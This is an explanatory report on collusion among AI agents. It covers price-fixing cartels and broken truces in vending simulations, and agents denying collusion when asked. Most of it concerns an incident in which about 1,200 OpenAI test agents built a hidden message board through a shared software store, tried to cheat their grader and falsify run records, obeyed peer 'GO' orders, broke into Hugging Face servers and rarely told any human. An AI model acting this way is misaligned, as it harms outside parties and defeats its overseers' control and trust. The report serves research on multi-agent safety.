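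An agent that accepts a tool has only attempted to collude, because its chosen partner can refuse. GPT-4.1 always accepted the hints under the original offer, but 97% of the time it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner. Claude refused, so only 3% of the offers led to an alliance.

When alliances did form, they were very effective. In Zeng and Rudzicz's study of four small open models, two Liar's Bar players who got a private channel then challenged 30.7% of the time, compared with 97.6% in games where no channel was available. Their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About three-quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. The channel results are better evidence of the agents' own tendencies than the hint results, because the Liar's Bar hints told partners not to challenge each other.

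A principal shouldn't rely on asking agents afterwards whether they colluded. When an observer could see only the agent's report, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied having accepted the secret tool, while Opus 5 never denied it. Sonnet 5 also always denied having accepted a fair alternative, so its denials don't show that it was specifically hiding collusion.

### Cartels among vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has observed collusion over much longer periods. In its Vending-Bench Arena, each agent runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year and can email its competitors. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there.

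Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a later Claude model that fixed prices less often. In one case, Opus 4.8 considered whether competitors might report it for collusion, concluded that the rules didn't forbid price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also frequently threatened sellers with a price war if they undercut the agreed price, the kind of punishment that the repeated-pricing condition assumes. Elsewhere it declined to collude because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks it declined to avoid the consequences rather than for ethical reasons.

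Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 started every cartel in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but this doesn't fully explain the difference in collusion, because the share of its emails that concerned coordination was more than twice as high.

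Fable 5 started cartels but still finished the Arena behind both competitors. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Both Claude models often seemed to know that they were in a simulation. They might be more careful with real customers, but the experiments can't show this.

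Agents often broke their agreements. In a later contest, agents running Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 emailed one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 also finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

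The rules of the Arena may encourage this. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, quotes a prompt that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. If only the most profitable agents survive, a cartel that raises everyone's profits equally improves nobody's ranking. An agent then does best by persuading the others to keep their prices high while undercutting them. The contest also ends after a year, so the threat of retaliation weakens as the end approaches.

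### Anthropic's explanation from training

Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed the cartels, lies and threats to business-specific training and to training that taught Claude to resist adversarial agents. Anthropic left out both when it developed Opus 4.8, and according to Anderson, the behaviours disappeared. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 no longer deceived others or tried to gain power over competitors, but still fixed prices. The training therefore probably made collusion more common but wasn't its only cause. Successive models also differ in many other ways, so a firmer test would compare versions of the same model with and without this training.

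In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that removing the training probably made the model somewhat worse at handling adversarial situations. In the vending simulation, Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and the prices it negotiated were about twice as high. Developers would like an agent that stands up to a dishonest supplier but doesn't conspire with a competitor, and the training that Anthropic removed apparently didn't teach the model to do one without the other.

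### How human cartels form and fail

Talking helps people collude, too. In 2012, the economists Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann published experiments in which people set prices in groups of different sizes. Groups of every size made higher profits when they could chat, and they continued to collude after the researchers turned the chat off. Closing a private channel between agents may likewise fail to stop collusion if the agreement is still in their contexts. Resetting those contexts would remove the agreement, unless the agents also saved it in their notes.

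The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret discounts are a central problem for cartels, because a seller that loses customers can't easily tell whether a partner has cheated or demand has fallen. Agents that read every listing can notice an open price cut within one round, which makes agreements easier to sustain, but they are no better than people at seeing a discount offered in a private message.

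Competition authorities exploit mistrust between cartel members. In the United States, the first company to confess to a cartel can avoid criminal charges, so each member has a reason to confess before the others do. Opus 4.8's worry about being reported suggests that a similar rule might deter some agents, and the Arena already has a tool for reporting unfair behaviour. The rule might work less well on copies of one model, because a copy that expects the others to stay silent whenever it does has less reason to confess first.

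## A test case: about 1,200 agents on one message board

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to talk to one another, although the company meant them to work alone. In five days, about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files to one message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Every participant was a live agent, whereas most conformity tests use scripted peers.

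Wijk and colleagues, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Their findings show what conformity, deference, free-riding and collusion look like when nobody has set up the situation to produce them.

### How the board began

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, a virtual computer that was meant to keep it apart from the others. But the sandboxes all fetched software from the same store, where agents could notice traces of one another. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

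On 8 July, an agent named PHASEONE10841 found that it could create folders in this store. After deciding that its task was impossible, it put a request for help in a folder's name. Other agents found the request and replied through folder names too. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!"

According to OpenAI, agents had already built an earlier message board in the store. An agent in training left a note there on 12 May asking for a missing file, and others built the board from such notes. OpenAI erased it in early July, without recognising its significance, when it rebuilt the store after an outage. The internal model had trained while that board existed, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes reinforced this kind of improvised communication.

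Most of the agents on the new board were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. To pass anyway, the agents tried to cheat the automatic grader and falsify the records of their own runs, and most of them attacked Hugging Face to try to learn how the grader worked.

Most of these agents already had the correct answer but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had got it. Their instructions and the published paper on ExploitGym both gave them reason to think so, but OpenAI's version made no such check. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so an agent that passed could not tell the others. Hundreds of agents shared this error, and OpenAI concluded that the whole effort did not improve their scores.

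### The agent that handed out the work

About ten hours after the board began, another agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 introduced itself. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. It had a much larger budget left, so PHASEONE10841 decided to let it take over the research and posted a compressed file of notes for it. PHASEONE[big] accepted PHASEONE10841's conclusions along with its findings. It decided not to inspect some code again because the notes covered it. A message from PHASEONE10841 also repeated the false belief about the grader.

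PHASEONE[big] saw "too many duplicate efforts" on the board and, without being appointed coordinator, began telling particular agents what to work on. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and that its share fell from nearly 20% on 9 July to 5% by 11 July. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

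Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* calls the result "a sprawling hierarchy". It seems to have been looser than that, since about nine in ten assignments came from agents other than PHASEONE[big]. PHASEONE[big] also played only a small part in directing the attack on Hugging Face. Other agents took over that role, including JAN183411, which had made the technical breakthrough that let the agents run commands on the company's servers. Agents divided the attack into "lanes", and newcomers often assigned themselves to one.

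Agents also formed teams with others that had the same task. There were plenty of potential teammates, because 20,000 agents spread evenly over 898 tasks would put about 22 on each. Teammates could still learn from one another because they had started at different times and tried different things.

### Mailboxes, holds and signatures

Software sorted most of the board's messages by their opening words. This is what it found for 7–13 July, not counting about 5,200 files:

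| Kind of message | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas, including replies | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination, such as plans, claims and vetoes | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

Only about one message in twenty was openly about coordination, although this misses any orders that agents put inside ordinary replies.

All of this went into one list, which took more and more tokens to read as it grew. On 9 July, an agent noted that the list had reached 14 megabytes. At four characters per token, that would be about 3.5 million tokens, more than three times what GPT-5.6 Sol can take in at once. The agent made a folder to serve as its mailbox, but nobody posted in it. About five hours later, another agent had the same problem and came up with the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. This time an agent working on the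 same task made one too, other agents copied them, and by the end of 13 July the software had counted about 19,500 mailbox messages.

Two agents invented mailboxes within hours of each other, as one would expect from copies of a model in the same situation. This is weak evidence that the shared model was the cause, though, because people with an overflowing message list would probably think of mailboxes too.

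The agents also developed rules for sharing files and equipment. An owner was responsible for a shared item, and agents used HOLD to ask others to wait, GO to tell them to proceed, and VETO or STOP to block an action. These rules sometimes worked well. In one team, agent B owned a file that the others needed. The file disappeared and B stopped answering. Agent D had a spare copy but hesitated, because only B was allowed to write there. D looked up how long a teammate had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D.

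Any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. Agents then began to sign important messages. Each signing agent published a key that others could use to check that later messages came from the same sender. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

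Signatures show that the agent posting GO is the same one that published the key, but not that it has any right to give the order. None of the agents had that right, since only OpenAI could have granted it.

### Forty seconds to object

A veto rule protects a group only if the agents that would object see the proposal in time. One agent announced a plan with higher stakes than usual, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody did. An agent that checks the board every five minutes has only a 13% chance of looking during a 40-second window, so silence on this board was very weak evidence of consent.

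Agents also ignored the rules, which they had invented but had no way to enforce. One agent kept to a hold but noticed that many others were violating it. Another was alarmed that somebody had changed its team's files despite its own HOLD, which meant a scheduled job would run the wrong thing. OpenAI quotes a complaint about a colleague whose programs kept blocking a team's queue: "They ignored our pause requests."

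Some mistakes spread because agents trusted another agent that sounded confident. After two waves of sandbox restarts, one agent predicted when the next wave would come and persuaded others to hurry their plans. The restarts came much later than it had predicted.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents on the board reached several technical milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached, however long it ran. But they found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July, the agents had still not found the general method of cheating they were looking for.

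### "Peers doing it"

One agent recognised that attacking an outside company was beyond its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is the clearest sign of conformity in the transcripts, because the agent treated its peers' behaviour as a reason to act.

The participation figures look like conformity too. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, making up at least 480 of the roughly 700 attackers. Most of the other attackers must have reached the board later, and later arrivals tended to join the attack soon after they got there.

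But the timing also fits persuasion. On the morning of 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. The share climbed above 90% after one agent got data out of Hugging Face's servers and another reproduced the result. An agent that joined then might have been following the crowd or responding to evidence that the attack worked.

The agents' stated reasons don't settle the question. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons: 97 showed interest in the grader, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 had an assignment or a share of the work from others, and 21 wanted to help their peers or return favours. No label covered joining because others had joined, so nobody knows how many agents reasoned like the one above. Accounts of the main motive also differ. *Deviant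 Machines* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis suggested the agents wanted solutions to the test.

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so "peers doing it" may have helped them justify something they were already inclined to do. Experiments in which agents copied a teammate's forbidden shortcut show that imitation can be a cause, but they can't show how much it contributed here.

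To test whether conformity helped explain why agents joined, an experimenter could give new agents the state of the board just after the breakthrough and vary only how many others seemed to have joined. If participation rose with that number, conformity would be part of the explanation. The 480 agents can't replace this test, because nearly all ran on one model and read the same messages.

### Obeying the collective

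The evidence of deference is stronger, because some agents gave another agent's wishes as their reason. A coordinator wanted to use an agent called KAM1196A in an experiment that would probably ruin that agent's run. KAM1196A wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

The other agents treated JAN183411's technical success as if it gave that agent the right to give orders. After its breakthrough, JAN183411 asked the others to hold while it prepared the next step. One agent reasoned, "Need respect JAN hold", and OpenAI reports that the group complied.

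One agent stopped because running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". The message set a six-minute deadline and contained no argument, but the agent called it "authorization". Subagent training might explain such obedience, but this has not been tested.

Agents also deferred to the board as a whole, seeking permission from it although it was the wrong party to ask. One agent had obtained access to a cloud service and, in Wijk and colleagues' paraphrase, considered itself free to explore because no hold on the board forbade it. Another found an exposed private key and called for urgent containment, but it posted the call to the board instead of looking for a human.

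The same habit once prevented harm. An agent with access to someone else's email account proposed writing to a Hugging Face customer to ask for access to a dataset the customer owned. It worried that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulation of a person to get around security, so it asked the board to consent or veto. Another agent, named 38148C, vetoed the plan on ethical grounds. The first agent reasoned, "Clear VETO, do not email", and dropped the idea. 38148C was apparently the same agent that had found working Hugging Face credentials and discovered the first way to extract data from the company's servers.

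### Why nobody seemed to free-ride

An agent could have free-ridden by working only on its own task while urging others to do research that helped everyone, but Wijk and colleagues noticed none doing this. A small fraction of agents did stick to their own tasks, but most shared what they found, and some passed on their knowledge as their runs were ending.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because none of the investigators' twelve automated searches of the transcripts looked specifically for free-riding, though one looked for agents that helped their peers. Agents also gave up little by contributing, unlike players in a public goods game. An agent could post a discovery in a few words and lost nothing when others used it. Since the agents thought they all faced the same obstacle, work for the group could also benefit the agent doing it.

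Agents that risked their own runs are a better test. Some experiments could crash an agent's sandbox or leave it unable to finish its task, and the results would help only the agents still running. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left. One volunteer, 53927, said it would report back but never posted again, and its transcript ends right after its experiment. During another set of experiments, seven agents stopped within five minutes, more than in any other five minutes of the surrounding 16 hours, although the investigators did not confirm that the experiments caused this.

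Some of these agents gave reasons that sound altruistic, and others reasoned that they had nothing to lose. Agents called themselves "poisoned" if they had seen an answer they weren't supposed to see, because they expected the grader to disqualify them. One poisoned agent, which still had a very large budget, hesitated to end its run early but then concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

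That calculation was wrong. The grader would not have disqualified these agents, and they could have passed by submitting the answer they already had. They gave up chances of success because the whole group shared a false belief, which recruiters also used to pressure them.

One of the agents under pressure, KAM1196A, had promised to run an experiment but then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it was poisoned and had no score to lose, said the result would save "hundreds", and asked it to "please honor commit". KAM1196A wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness required it to go ahead. It seems to have decided to go ahead, but the investigators couldn't confirm that it did.

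At least one agent put its own task ahead of the group. Agent 49903 invented a kind of risky experiment that several others tried near the end of their runs. When its own turn came, 49903 estimated that a more ambitious version had less than a 5% chance of being useful and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its task, so it cancelled the experiment minutes before submitting. This isn't quite free-riding, since 49903 had supplied the idea.

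### Collusion without much secrecy

The agents' conduct meets every part of the definition of collusion. They acted together to improve their scores, and they spoiled OpenAI's test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents colluded explicitly, writing down their plans, although no prompt had asked them to. Their collusion went much further than in experiments that gave two teammates a private channel, where unprompted collusion mostly amounted to vague hints with little effect. This may be because many agents on the board had impossible tasks and were looking for the same way out of them, while the teammates had no particular reason to favour each other.

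The agents often reasoned about evading automatic checks but rarely about evading people, which they had no need to do because nobody was reading the board. An OpenAI team had seen activity on the board in late May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious traffic to a test whose agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, OpenAI's security team received the alert that exposed the whole affair. According to OpenAI, the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in.

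None of the agents alerted a human to the attack. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that considered doing so and found between 3 and 6, or less than half a percent. One thought that reporting was not its task. Others saw no way to do it ("No user", one remarked) and didn't look for one. The result might be different in ordinary use, where an agent usually has a person to write to. It is still striking that so many agents recognised the attack as out of bounds and so few thought of telling anyone.

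A few agents refused to take part. One reasoned, "Current board shows people gaining HF worker RCE, clearly unethical. We won't" (RCE is the ability to run one's own code on someone else's computer). OpenAI also reports that some agents acted to stop the transfer of private data. Based on the participation figures, up to about 50 of the 533 established agents may have stayed out, but the figures don't show how many did so on principle.

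### How far the evidence can be trusted

The 90% participation rate comes from an unusual group. The 1,200 agents on the board were at most 6% of those launched, and most had impossible tasks and had gone looking for a way around them. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. A random sample of agents on solvable tasks might have behaved very differently.

OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its products normally have, to measure the models' full abilities. It later tested how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and the rate was more than a hundred times lower with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. That is reassuring about ordinary products, but the test measured what an agent does at the start, not what it would do after reading hundreds of persuasive messages from other agents.

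The records are fairly complete. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages and traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and six more to a likely author. They estimate that the records cover a little over 90% of the board's activity. But the main period they studied ends on 13 July, and a large share of the agents, including the attack's leading coordinators, stopped at the same time early on 12 July for unknown reasons. It isn't clear how the group would have developed if those agents had kept running.

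The analysis is less reliable than the records. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. These agents missed data, invented differences, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an analysis agent described a deceptive action without making the deception clear. The investigators found no lies but couldn't rule them out.

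This most affects statements about why agents acted or how well they coordinated, which depend on a model's interpretation of long and cryptic texts. Quotations and message counts are easy to check against the records. The investigators suspected that their analysis agents made the coordination look more impressive than it was, so the accounts of failed vetoes and ignored holds deserve at least as much weight as the successes.

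### Rare accident or general pattern

OpenAI and outside researchers disagree more about how likely the incident is to happen again than about what happened. OpenAI calls it "an outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals, all at once. On this view, the remedies are better-behaved models, stronger sandboxes and closer monitoring.

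More generally, Anderson thinks a group can lack safety properties that each of its members has. For example, each agent might be easy to correct or monitor alone, while the group is not. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a study that set out to reproduce the incident, reaches a similar conclusion. Some of the steps, such as leaving a file in a shared store or asking for help, were not very serious on their own, but they led to a serious attack when thousands of runs could build on one another. Tests that examine one agent at a time would miss how these steps combine.

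Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, but their account complicates both readings. The agents helped one another, often to their own detriment, and their cooperation made the attack possible. Training models to cooperate better could therefore make this kind of failure worse unless they also learn when to refuse one another.

Agents have repeatedly found ways to communicate. OpenAI's agents had improvised message boards since May, and two appeared independently on 8 July. Anderson notes that the Mythos 5 agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests coordinated through public code repositories. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found that one configuration line listing a shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. The replication went no further than this first step, because none of the 233 agents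 that held a key opened the board, and so no agent passed a key to another.

The attack by 700 agents is so far a single case, and OpenAI may be right that it took an unusual combination of causes. Anderson expects rogue groups to become more ambitious, because agents with large goals have more reason to recruit help, but concedes that the evidence from this case is mixed. The agents never stopped trying to pass their test, but some also began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group in general, and one said it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

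Rerunning the test with a shared board but only solvable tasks would help decide between the two views. If agents then used the board to swap ordinary advice, the impossible tasks were the main cause, and giving agents an acceptable way to stop would remove much of the danger. If they again got drawn into one another's projects and took orders from whoever posted them, fixing the tasks would not be enough.
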